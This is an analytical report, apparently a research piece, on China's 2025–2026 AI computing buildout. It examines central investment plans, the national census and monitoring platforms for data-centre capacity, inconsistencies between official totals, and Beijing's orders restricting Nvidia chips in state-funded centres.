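The projects making news in 2026 were much larger than many of those from the boom. Local governments had been building centres of about a thousand chips, while Qingyang and Jinan were now planning for 100,000. The ban on small projects may have contributed to this change, but customers also wanted larger clusters. A city responding only to demand from companies such as ByteDance would have made the same choice.

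### From warnings to an investment drive

Beijing changed its tone in April 2026, when the Politburo made computing one of the six national networks. It repeated the instruction on 30 July, according to China News Service's *“六张网”为经济高质量发展提供坚实支撑* (2026).

刘 (2026), in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, gives the NDRC's investment figures for 2026–2030. Computing would get an estimated 4 trillion yuan, an average of 800 billion a year. Power grids would get more than 5 trillion and underground pipes about 5 trillion.

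Most of that sum could come from three companies. 赛格大道 puts planned investment for 2026 at more than 200 billion yuan for Alibaba, about 180 billion for Tencent and at least 300 billion for ByteDance. These plans total about 680 billion yuan, or 85% of the yearly average. Some of the money will go abroad or to other purposes, but China could come close to the estimate without building more half-empty county data centres.

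One reason for the drive was the weak economy. 金融界's *国家发改委：深入实施“东数西算”工程* (2026) reports that the NDRC, in setting out its work for the second half of 2026, listed the six networks under raising domestic demand and halting the fall in investment. Demand for computing had also risen enormously since the first curbs, and the large technology firms were short of chips, so a warning about surplus computing power made less sense in April 2026 than a year earlier.

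The NDRC kept up its warnings. At the meeting on 30 July it called for "orderly" building of computing facilities, and China News Service reported the next day that localities must not all rush into the computing network at once. But on 31 July the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, also said that the agency wanted physical construction on the six networks as soon as possible, as 刘 reports.

In June, another NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, had said that market forces would play a decisive role in the computing network, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The phrase is a stock formula in Chinese policy, so it doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing was handing the decision to companies. Chongqing used it in its 2025 draft, next to a table of annual targets for the city's computing capacity in PFLOPS.

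The NDRC also said that companies make most of the investment in computing, and that its own job was to guide planning and help projects get the resources they need. That fits with the requirement for a purchase agreement. Beijing seems to have wanted companies with customers to build many data centres in the places it preferred.

Because a local investment platform is also a company, a county can present its project as a market investment, borrow for it through the platform, and ask a friendly state firm to sign the purchase agreement. To stop this, reviewers would have to check whether the customer needs the chips.

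### Disobedience or a correct reading?

Local governments that kept building in 2025 mostly weren't defying a clear order. Beijing had told them to avoid waste and duplication but had also offered them vouchers and bond money for computing. Building in Jiashan and Qingyang followed the hub plan. Even outside the clusters, officials could cite the words "in principle" to justify building.

They also read Beijing's intentions fairly well. Nine months after Xi's question, computing was a national investment priority. By October Xinhua's *强基赋能 夯实高质量发展底座* (2026) was reporting that the six networks had moved from planning to implementation. An official who had cancelled a project because of Xi's remark would by then have had fewer results than a neighbour who kept building. There was also a precedent for building first, since Xinjiang had built outside the 2022 map and later received the hubs'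 privileges.

Officials who judged Beijing's policy correctly could still lose the city's money on a particular data centre.

Disobedience is a more convincing explanation where a local government backed a small centre after March 2025, or a large one outside the clusters after November. Jinan may be an example. But there is no known case of Beijing punishing an official for such a project. In 2026, 盛 and colleagues were still proposing that Beijing hold officials to account and freeze approvals in places with idle centres, which suggests that these penalties were not in regular use.

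The unpublished instructions may have stopped many small projects that nobody outside the government heard about. The weak state spending outside Xinjiang in 2025 would be consistent with that. A list of the projects that reviewers refused after 20 March 2025, with their reasons, would do much to settle the question, but the NDRC has not published one.

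## Counting the country's computing power and selling what is idle

In spring 2025, the NDRC, MIIT and the NDA ordered a national census of computing centres and left local authorities to carry it out.

In Shanghai, for example, a census notice of 17 April required telecoms operators, cloud companies and firms that run computing facilities to describe their centres as they stood at midnight on 31 March, whether open, under construction or only planned. The city asked for the number of chips, the share made in China, total capacity, racks, racking rate, investment and energy use. Firms had until 22 April to hand in two stamped paper copies and a USB stick.

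Each firm bore "first responsibility" for its own figures and normally couldn't change them later. The notice threatens to hold firms accountable for false data but doesn't mention anyone visiting a machine room. Shanghai firms had already filled in MIIT's register in January, so the three agencies probably needed more information than it contained.

The census covered chips better than it covered their use. The notice lists the racking rate, which measures how full the racks are, but not utilisation, although the form may have covered that under "operations". A hall full of servers that nobody had rented could therefore have appeared to be doing well.

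The agencies don't seem to have published the census results, but the NDRC's later growth figure implies about 750 EFLOPS on the date of the census, which may be the census total.

### What a self-reported count can miss

Firms and cities had reasons to overstate or understate their computing power. A city with a target in PFLOPS looks better if it reports a high number, while a company with smuggled Nvidia chips is safer leaving them out. The census also gave firms a chance to present a vague idea as a settled plan and so avoid the NDRC's closer scrutiny, which applied to projects planned after 20 March, eleven days before the census date. There is no evidence that firms did this.

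The count could also be wrong even if every firm reported honestly. The company that owns a building, the one that owns the chips and the cloud provider that rents them out might each report the same machines. Chips still in their boxes belong to no facility, so they might be left out. The notice was meant to cover all the general and AI computing in the city, but it was not clearly addressed to a university or carmaker with its own cluster.

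Chinese local governments also have a record of inflating their numbers. In January 2018 Inner Mongolia's government admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. A year earlier, Liaoning's governor admitted that the province had faked its fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. For years, the provinces' GDP figures added up to more than the national total.

Officials wanted those numbers to look good, as they now do with computing capacity. The comparison is imperfect, because companies filled in the computing census and chips are easier to check than industrial output. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but no agency seems to have done this nationally.

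*全国数据资源统计调查制度* (2025), the rules for a separate NDA survey of data resources, quotes the Statistics Law, which forbids false, incomplete or late answers. The law also bars officials from using an identifiable firm's answers for anything except statistics. Shanghai's census notice doesn't cite the law. If the census fell outside it, the NDRC could look up a firm's return when reviewing the firm's next project, and a firm that expected this had a reason to distort its answers. The law's protection might have made firms more honest, but it would also have stopped Beijing from using their returns against them.

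The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization carries out energy inspections at larger facilities, which offer a partial check. A centre that claimed thousands of busy chips but used hardly any electricity would stand out. However, the inspectors check for energy efficiency, and a centre with thousands of idle chips would also use little power.

### Two monitoring platforms

The census was soon out of date because official AI capacity nearly tripled in the following fifteen months. By 2026 the central government was running two continuous monitoring systems, one under MIIT and one under the NDA.

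MIIT's platform is the China Computing Platform. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reports that ten provincial-level regions connected their own platforms to it in August 2025. By September 2026, all 31 regions in mainland China had done so. The information seems to go from each computing centre to its province and then to MIIT, so MIIT depends on what each province collects.

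Xinhua's report on the announcement, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026), listed the problems that had led to the new system: scattered centres, an unclear resource base, slow monitoring and weak coordination between regions. An "unclear resource base" means that officials didn't know how much computing power there was. 人民邮电报 (2026), the telecoms industry's newspaper, used the same words. Seventeen months earlier, the three agencies had ordered a census to find out how much there was.

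He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said the platform could now be used to establish the country's total computing power and watch how centres were running. His statement describes what the system can do, but MIIT has not said what share of the country's chips it covers. A province counts as connected whether its platform covers every centre or only a few. In June 2026, the NDRC's spokesperson had said that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and dispatch still needed a breakthrough, 中国网 reported.

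The NDA's system is still officially a trial. 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that the system monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS in August 2026 and that more than 20 dispatch operators, which match customers with computing power, had joined. The NDA gives its coverage in PFLOPS and MIIT gives it in provinces, so the figures don't show which platform covers more. It is also unclear whether the two platforms share data.

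### What "monitoring" means in Xiamen

Neither agency has explained in detail what its platform receives. The best guide is *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), a technical specification for a city platform in Xiamen, on the south-east coast. The national platforms may work differently.

Every day, each computing centre in Xiamen is supposed to send the city the brand, model and rated speed of every AI chip. It is also supposed to name each customer and report how much computing power the customer rents, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips. Another record gives the hourly load on each customer's chips. If centres comply, Xiamen knows far more about them than Beijing could have learned from the 2025 census.

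The headline number can still be misleading because the specification defines the "usage rate" as the share of capacity that customers have leased, so leased chips count as used even when they are idle. Someone would have to check the hourly records to see that they are idle.

Capacity is also easy to overstate. If a manufacturer gives a range of speeds for a chip, the centre reports the highest. The specification doesn't say which numerical precision to use. Its sample data lists two Huawei cards, the Atlas 300T Pro and the Atlas 300I Duo, at 280 trillion operations a second each. Huawei rates the Duo at that speed only for 8-bit arithmetic, and at half that for 16-bit. This is only sample data, but an operator who made the same mistake would report twice the cards' 16-bit capacity.

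The larger weakness is that the data centre's own software sends the reports, so automatic monitoring of this kind is still self-reporting, though it is much faster than a form on a USB stick. Encryption and a digital signature show who sent a report and that nobody altered it on the way, but they can't show that the chips exist.

Each report must also label the centre's computing pool "public", the only value the specification allows. "Public" probably means available to outside customers, because the system is built around leases and contracts. A company that kept a whole cluster for its own models would have nothing to enter in many of the fields.

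### Are private companies' clusters included?

The NDA has not named the companies whose computing power it monitors, but the total it reports, 1,450 EFLOPS, is about nine times what the state procurement counted by Reuters would buy. That procurement came to 39.5 billion yuan from 2023 to mid-2025, enough for about 160 EFLOPS at the price Longgang's platform paid for its first cluster.

The state telecoms companies and local investment platforms bought more than the procurement records show, but probably not enough to account for that gap. The NDA must therefore be getting figures from at least some of the large private technology firms.

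The NDA may not be getting much detail. A company's capacity might count as monitored if it sent the NDA a single total once a month, even if nobody in Beijing could tell which chips were running. CAICT's card-hour estimate for 2025 seems to leave out most of the country's chips, which suggests that such detail is scarce.

### Do the official totals agree?

The table gives the main official totals since the census. Where the source states a precision, it is 16-bit. The March 2025 figure is calculated from the growth rate the NDRC later reported.

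| Date | AI computing (EFLOPS) | Agency | Average added per month since previous figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of March 2025 | about 750 | NDRC | |
| Mid-2025 | 788 | CAICT | about 12 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | NDA | 134 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | NDRC | 97 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 101 |
| End of July 2026 | 2,450 | NDA | 265 |

The end-of-2025 figure comes from the NDA's annual report, as described in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The last two figures come from *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) and *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026).

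The last two figures differ by 12%, but they describe different dates. 高 and 向 clearly date the NDA's figure to the end of July, a month after MIIT's. MIIT reported growth of 177% over the year to June, or about 9% a month. Another month at that rate would bring its total to about 2,380 EFLOPS, 3% below the NDA's.

That probably understates the gap, because growth had slowed by 2026. Capacity grew by about 7% a month between the March figure, which the NDA also used, and the NDA's July figure. At that rate, the total at the end of June would have been just under 2,300 EFLOPS, about 5% above MIIT's figure.

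A 5% gap between the two agencies' totals is reasonable for something growing this fast, but it amounts to about 110 EFLOPS, roughly what all state procurement spending in 2023 and 2024 would buy at Longgang's price. MIIT could miss that much computing power and the totals would still look fairly close.

Agreement between the agencies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all rely on the same companies' returns and so repeat the same errors. The NDRC's spokesperson said the June 2026 total was 2.8 times the previous year's, according to 人民网's *截至6月底全国智能算力规模达到去年同期2.8倍* (2026). That matches MIIT's 177%, probably because the NDRC was using MIIT's figure. The NDA's 780 EFLOPS, reported in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), was also very close to CAICT's 788.

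The jump in late 2025 is harder to explain. Official capacity doubled in six months, after growing by about 5% in the previous three months. Large technology firms were building quickly, but some of the increase may come from older chips that nobody had counted before, because provinces were starting to connect to MIIT's platform and officials now had the census returns. The agencies have not separated the new chips from the older ones. If many were older, the 177% growth rate is also too high.

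### The part that nobody is watching

The share of the country's computing power covered by the NDA's platform fell during 2026. CGTN (2026), the state's international broadcaster, reported that the platform had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS at the end of March, about 73%. By August it monitored 1.45 million PFLOPS, which was 59% of the NDA's total for July, or 66% of MIIT's lower total for June.

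In September, People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) put the share of computing power being monitored at over 60% and said the platform was moving towards a single national ledger. The share is over 60% of MIIT's total but just under 60% of the NDA's, unless the NDA had added more centres in the meantime.

In the four months after March, the country's total rose by about 570,000 PFLOPS, while the monitored amount rose by only 80,000. The unmonitored part nearly doubled, from about 510,000 PFLOPS to a million. Some of that increase may be temporary, if new centres take a few months to connect. But a million PFLOPS is more than the whole country had a year earlier, and the NDA seems to have known about it only as part of the national total.

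Official figures become even less reliable in translation. In July 2026 MIIT announced a national racking rate of 71.4%, which suggests that the country had passed its 60% target by then. Xinhua's English report, *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026), called this an "overall utilization rate". Anyone who read only the English would wrongly conclude that nearly three-quarters of China's computing power was in use.

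Central agencies appear to know most about the largest sites. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that at the end of June China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Together they must hold at least 520,000 chips. If those chips were only as powerful as Zhongwei's, they would provide at least 364 EFLOPS, or 17% of MIIT's total. The true share is probably much higher, since some of these sites have far more than 10,000 chips.

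MIIT's new target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 requires growth of about 40% a year. At the pace of the year to June 2026, China would reach it by the end of 2027. MIIT may expect building to slow sharply, or it may have chosen a target it was almost certain to meet. Its 2023 plan aimed for about 105 EFLOPS by 2025, and the NDA's total for the end of 2025 was fifteen times as high. A change in numerical precision could account for much of that difference, which is one reason the older Chinese totals are so hard to use.

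### Checking the total against chip sales and electricity

IDC's estimate that 2.7 million AI chips were sold in China in 2024 gives a rough check on the official total of 788 EFLOPS for mid-2025. If those were the only AI chips in the country, they would average 0.29 PFLOPS each, less than a third of an H100's performance. Any other chips would lower the average.

| Average speed per chip | What 2.7 million chips would provide |
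| --- | --- |
| 0.25 PFLOPS, as in Gansu Yisuan's cluster | 675 EFLOPS |
| 0.28 PFLOPS, as for the Atlas 300T Pro | 756 EFLOPS |
| 0.7 PFLOPS, as in Zhongwei | 1,890 EFLOPS |

The official total is large enough to include one year's purchases only if most of the chips were weak. This is possible, because Nvidia's H20, designed for China under American export rules, provides only about 0.15 PFLOPS, and IDC's count may include many small cards for running trained models. Some chips were also still in storage.

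But China also had chips from before 2024 and from the first half of 2025. With those included, the official total looks more likely to be too low than too high. The official figure doubled in the next six months, which would make sense if the mid-2025 count had missed a lot. Sales data can't show how much it missed, because a plausible change in what we assume about the average chip more than doubles the estimate. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty.

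Electricity use provides another check on the official total. *People's Daily* reports that all Chinese computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 19 gigawatts. At 2.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, the AI computing reported for the end of 2025 would draw about 3.3 gigawatts at full load. The official total is therefore physically plausible, but a much larger one would be too, since another 1,000 EFLOPS would add only about 2 gigawatts.

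The bills for individual sites would be much more useful than the national total. The state-owned grid companies measure how much power each large site uses. Beijing could compare those readings with the list of registered centres and look for heavy users that aren't on it. This would work best for busy clusters, because idle chips use less power. A site with its own wind or solar supply might also be harder to detect. Inspectors would still have to find out whether the machines were AI chips or ordinary servers. There is no public sign that either monitoring platform uses electricity bills this way.

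Outsiders can also look for new buildings, but chips don't always need them. China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to Global Times. If 28.6% of them were empty, as MIIT's racking rate for June 2026 implies, the unused racks had a combined rating of nearly 10 gigawatts. That is about twice the power that all 2,185 EFLOPS of China's AI computing would draw. Many old racks lack the cooling for dense AI servers, but a company could still install many chips in existing halls.

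### A national market for spare computing power

The government also wants a register of computing power so that it can sell what is idle. In July 2025 Reuters reported that MIIT was working with China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom to connect data centres and sell their surplus computing power through a national, state-run cloud service. "Everything will be handed over to our cloud," Chen Yili, deputy chief engineer of CAICT, had told a conference in June.

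MIIT's plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, is less sweeping. It sets targets for the end of 2026 of having common technical standards and identification codes, and of having the leading computing companies connect their public computing power. By 2028, standardised connections should link most public computing power nationwide. Since private companies can have "public" computing power, the term must mean capacity offered to outside customers. Capacity that Alibaba or ByteDance keeps for its own models would be excluded.

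*国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* describes a system with one national node and regional and industry nodes below it. A computing centre registers its resources with a node, which gives them a standard code. The node connects to the centre's systems and shares its information with the national node. A customer then describes a job, the node recommends suitable computing power, and the network carries the data there. The node also handles the sale and monitors the job.

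The codes could improve the national count even if few customers used the market. If every cluster had a single code, officials could see when two companies or cities were reporting the same machines. But centres would have to register first, and a centre with no spare capacity to sell has little reason to register.

The telecoms companies are an obvious choice to run such a market because they own the long-distance networks, but they also compete with the centres they are supposed to help. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile's AI data centres have a contracted scale of over 7 gigawatts, which is more power than all the AI computing in MIIT's June total would draw. A company with that much capacity of its own to fill may not try hard to find customers for a county centre in Hubei.

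### Why computing power is harder to share than electricity

Officials often compare the computing network with the power grid. Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center told *People's Daily* that computing centres are like power stations and communications networks like power lines. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said the computing network should work similarly to the grid, over which power stations sell surplus electricity.

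The analogy with electricity holds for moving demand to where there is spare supply. But customers can use electricity from a dam or a coal plant interchangeably, while a program written for an Nvidia chip may not run on a Huawei one.

Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* calls it impossible to combine Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's equivalent software, CANN, in one seamless cloud. The article suggests that MIIT may have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help fill the Nvidia clusters but not the Huawei ones. Chen was more optimistic, telling the conference that users would only have to specify how much computing and network capacity they needed, not which chips.

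Who is right depends on what the customer is buying. Chen's vision is realistic for a company that wants to use a popular finished model, because each centre can adapt the model to its chips once, and every customer can then send it requests in the same format. The China Computing Platform already offers more than 300 models. A company that has written its own training software for Nvidia chips can't avoid the problem so easily.

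Small centres can't simply be combined to train a large model, because training needs very fast links between chips. Ten idle centres with 1,000 chips each, spread across ten provinces, are a poor substitute for one cluster of 10,000. They could each take a smaller job or run models for users, if there were enough of that work.

Network delay is a smaller obstacle for most of this work, and the government reports more than 70 new high-capacity links between hubs and other important regions. Moving large amounts of data can still be slow, since a one-gigabit-per-second line at full speed would need more than nine days to carry 100 terabytes. That wait might be acceptable before a month of training, but not before a job that takes an afternoon.

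Basic commercial arrangements are unsettled too, less than two years before the 2028 target. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch platform, told *People's Daily* that it was still unclear how dispatch should work, whether one body should be in charge and how participants should share the income. Subsidies that favour local suppliers, such as Beijing's small-firm voucher, also work against a national market.

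### How much has the platform sold?

By September 2026 the China Computing Platform's "computing supermarket" had more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 suppliers and more than 2,000 products, according to 人民邮电报. It had also collected billions of monitoring records. Neither MIIT nor the NDA seems to have published how many card-hours customers have bought or how much they paid.

If 10,000 users each rented one chip around the clock for a year, they would use 88 million card-hours, less than 4% of the 2025 surplus of about 2.4 billion. To absorb the whole surplus, the average user would have to rent about 27 chips. A few large customers could make up much of the difference, but they can negotiate directly with a cloud company and need a supermarket less.

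Some small customers benefit from this kind of service. An entrepreneur in Chengdu told *People's Daily* that renting remote computing power through a local platform had halved his costs, because he didn't have to buy servers. But this is a single account in an official newspaper about a different platform, and there is no way to tell whether the chips he rented would otherwise have been idle.

Officials say most of the work is still to come. He Baohong told 经济参考报 (2026) that the focus of policy was shifting from building computing facilities to whether anyone could find, schedule and use them. In September the State Council again called for stronger monitoring and dispatch. By then the large technology companies were short of chips, while a park in the west was still less than half used, so the national market had not yet matched these companies with the unused capacity.

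## Orders on which chips the centres may use

Software written for Nvidia's chips may not run on Huawei's, so the chips in a local centre limit who can rent it. In autumn 2025 Beijing began telling builders which chips they could buy. Many builders wanted Nvidia's, so these orders are a better test of central direction than the hub plan. Under that plan, companies could often build where they already wanted to.

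### The 2025 order against foreign chips

In November 2025, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that new data-centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese-made AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Builders of projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide on projects further along case by case.

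It is unclear what the 30% measures. A project with a finished hall and no servers could be nearly done when measured by floor space but barely started when measured by cost. A builder waiting for a delivery of Nvidia servers would naturally choose whichever measure put the project above 30%.

On paper, the order had a wide reach, because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. A private company could come under it by accepting a local grant. Reuters reviewed tenders and put state funding for AI data centres since 2021 at more than $100 billion. That is nearly twenty times the 39.5 billion yuan of state procurement that Reuters had counted from 2023 to mid-2025, so it presumably covers much more than direct government purchases.

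The order's reach is uncertain. Reuters' sources did not name the agency behind it, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide or only in some provinces. Neither the NDRC nor the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, responded to questions. The order might also not cover a state-funded data hall whose tenants bring their own servers, as the builder in Qingyang seems to expect.

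There is little evidence about compliance. One source said that some projects had stopped before construction, including one in an unnamed north-western province where a private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips. The company presumably didn't want to stop, so this is a small example of central direction. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade restrictions, lists the order as in force with no end date, but the entry relies on press reports. Nobody seems to have published how many centres removed chips or changed suppliers.

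A centre that removes its Nvidia chips can also sell them to a technology company without state funding. The order can therefore change which chips local centres use without reducing the number of foreign chips in the country.

### 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

Imports provide much stronger evidence of central direction. Nvidia says its share of the Chinese AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero in 2025, but American export controls could explain much of the fall. In December 2025, however, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same rated speed as an H100 but more memory.

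Two months later Nvidia still hadn't sold any H200s to China, an American export official said in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Either government could have been blocking sales at that point, but by November 2026 it was clearly Beijing. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, because Beijing had not approved large imports to the mainland, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Those chips could provide about 600 EFLOPS, more than a quarter of the AI computing that MIIT counted in June.

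Beijing let some H200s in under individual import licences, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow. Even if all ten Chinese firms with American approval had received 10,000 each, the total would be a sixth of the stockpile in Hong Kong.

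The companies badly wanted these chips. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that Tencent's president had already told investors the company spent less than planned in 2025 mainly because it couldn't get enough GPUs. The buyers had money and American permission, and the chips were just across the border, but most of the chips stayed there because Beijing withheld its approval. This is a clearer case of central control than anything in the record of Beijing's orders on where or how much to build.

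Three people told Reuters that small quantities of chips had still come in past the blockade, through intermediaries and indirect routes. The mainland price would probably not have tripled if the quantities had been large. The large firms could also use chips abroad, which reduced the restriction's effect on them.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. It is unclear whether Beijing will allow the cards into China. If it does, China's largest buyers will still depend heavily on Nvidia, despite the restrictions on the H200.

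### Why chips are easier to control than buildings

Almost any local government can put up a data centre building, but only a few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Customs officers can stop foreign chips at the border. Officials can also deal with the few largest buyers one by one, which they can't do with hundreds of counties.

Local centres depend on state money, which gives Beijing a second way to influence them. A lender or an official who approves bonds can ask which chips a project will use before funding it. Choosing Chinese chips also became easier in May 2026, when nine types, including some from Huawei, Alibaba and Moore Threads, passed a government security review, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*.

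But chips are small and valuable, and traders brought restricted ones into China throughout the boom. Customs checks work best on large, legal shipments like the one in Hong Kong and are much less effective against a few servers that reach a county centre through a chain of middlemen.

### The cost of using Chinese chips

Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent faced higher electricity bills after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025. Chinese chips are 30–50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, according to Financial Times figures in Wccftech's *China is actually subsidizing electricity*. If that means they do 30–50% less work per unit of electricity, the same job needs 1.4 to 2 times as much power. Technology companies complained to regulators. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia then cut large data centres'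 electricity bills by up to 50% if they used Chinese chips, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. Centres with foreign chips did not qualify.

A full 50% discount would cancel out even the worst of this disadvantage, but the saving is small next to the cost of a centre. A 10,000 PFLOPS centre that draws 21 megawatts, at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour before the discount, would save about 37 million yuan a year. That is less than 2% of the 2.2 billion yuan that Longgang planned to spend on a centre of that size. The discount makes it cheaper to obey Beijing, but it would hardly persuade a company that needs Nvidia's software to switch chips. It is also not strong evidence that the provinces were obeying Beijing, because all three contain hubs and want to attract data centres anyway.

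A shortage of Chinese chips is a bigger problem than their electricity use. Reuters reported in November 2025 that American sanctions on chipmaking equipment had limited the output of SMIC, a leading Chinese chip manufacturer. Hou Yu, of a state engineering consultancy, was more positive in Xinhua's *算力网如何迈向价值释放新阶段？* (2026), pointing out that Cambricon and Biren were already delivering chips at scale. But if Chinese chips had met demand, buyers would have had little reason to pay triple for H200 servers. Hou also wanted a special programme to develop high-end GPUs and the processes for making them.

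Beijing's exceptions suggest that it recognised the shortage. In July 2026, officials reportedly told large companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritise Chinese chips for inference. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a training bottleneck. The distinction makes technical sense because finished models are easier to move to Chinese chips than training software is.

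These exceptions do little for local centres. A county centre with state funding has to buy Chinese chips and then find customers whose software runs on them. Some centres were already idle because their hardware was hard to combine, and CAICT's 2026 report lists scattered, dissimilar chips among the growing constraints on the industry. The order may therefore have worsened the glut in the places that already had the fewest customers. But guaranteed sales also give Chinese chipmakers money to improve their products, and having more of their chips installed gives developers a reason to write software for them.

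### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, and government bonds and state funds would provide most of the money. Bloomberg's sources said the plan was still in early discussions and could change.

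The 80% share was more important news than the sum, which was not new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) traces the sum to January 2025, when officials launched guidelines for national data infrastructure and projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years.

Beijing does not seem to have published an adopted plan that includes the 80% share. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026), a report on the NDRC's July investment estimate, mentions no quota for Chinese chips. In September MIIT published a five-year plan, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划*, which calls for a "secure and controllable" communications industry, a much vaguer aim than an 80% share.

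An 80% target, even if adopted, would need to specify whether it meant a share of chips, computing power or spending. If 80 of every 100 chips were Chinese and ran at half the speed of the other 20, they would provide two-thirds of the computing power. Their share of spending would be different again.

The 80% target is also looser than the November 2025 order, which allowed no foreign chips in new state-funded projects. The two are compatible if the other 20% is for equipment other than AI chips. Otherwise, Beijing may have decided that a complete ban was impractical. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* suggests that even 80% could be more than Chinese chipmakers can supply.

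### Xinjiang's 115,000 Nvidia chips

About a year before the order, local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai, both outside the eight hubs, were approving centres designed to use Nvidia chips that nobody could legally sell to those centres. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reconstructed the plans from investment approvals, tenders and company filings.

About 80,500 of the chips were meant for a single state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The other 38 centres would have averaged about 900 each, a typical size for a local centre in the boom. Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, goes well beyond the evidence, since Bloomberg didn't find that anyone had secured the chips.

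| Stage | What Bloomberg's investigation found |
| --- | --- |
| Plans | More than 115,000 Nvidia chips, including H100s and H200s |
| Approval | Local governments approved 39 centres in late 2024 |
| Construction | Building was under way in Yiwu |
| Purchase | No explanation of how companies would get the chips |
| Installation | No evidence that China had gathered 115,000 of them |

RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that American officials doubted China could obtain so many banned chips, and that Nvidia warned that smuggled products were a poor basis for a large data centre. Both had an interest in playing down smuggling, but later Chinese figures support their claims.

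At about 1 PFLOPS each, the planned Nvidia chips would provide 115,000 PFLOPS. Xinjiang's total AI capacity was 18,500 PFLOPS in June 2026. Qinghai's was less than about 24,000, judging by the share held by China Unicom's site there. Even if all of this capacity came from Nvidia chips, it would be less than 40% of what was planned. Unless the official totals left out a great many chips, most of the planned Nvidia chips never arrived.

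The Xinjiang plans came before the ban on foreign chips, so local governments were not defying it. The plans do show that local officials would approve a project without a credible source for its main equipment. There seems to be no public account of whether the Yiwu site later switched to Chinese chips, which would be a useful test of the ban.

The orders are also poor evidence that central agencies knew what was happening. The chips appeared in documents that journalists could find, so officials in Beijing could have found them too, but there is no sign that anyone there had added up the chips. MIIT did not reply to Bloomberg's questions. The ministry may have known and preferred not to discuss a plan that relied on banned American chips.

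Beijing had a better chance of learning about chips once they were installed. Officials could calculate the number of foreign chips because the April 2025 census included a question about the share of Chinese ones. But that number would not show whether a company bought an Nvidia chip legally before the American controls or a trader smuggled it in later. The order to remove foreign chips doesn't prove that regulators had a list of them, since they could have sent the same instruction to every builder.

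Customs records should cover the Nvidia H200 chips that Beijing has let in, but probably not chips that came through middlemen. Beijing would have to learn about those from their owners. After November 2025, a state-funded centre that declared Nvidia chips risked being ordered to remove them, which gave owners a new reason to hide them.

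## Ulanqab and Horinger, where large firms took up the capacity

Some of the new data centres did find users, including in Ulanqab and Horinger, both in Inner Mongolia. Much of the building in these two places was for large firms that already had work for the chips. Ulanqab, a city of about 1.5 million people, was known mainly for its potatoes until technology firms started building there on a large scale. Horinger, on the edge of the regional capital, Hohhot, has a Huawei site that is among China's largest for AI.

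### How much of Ulanqab's capacity exists

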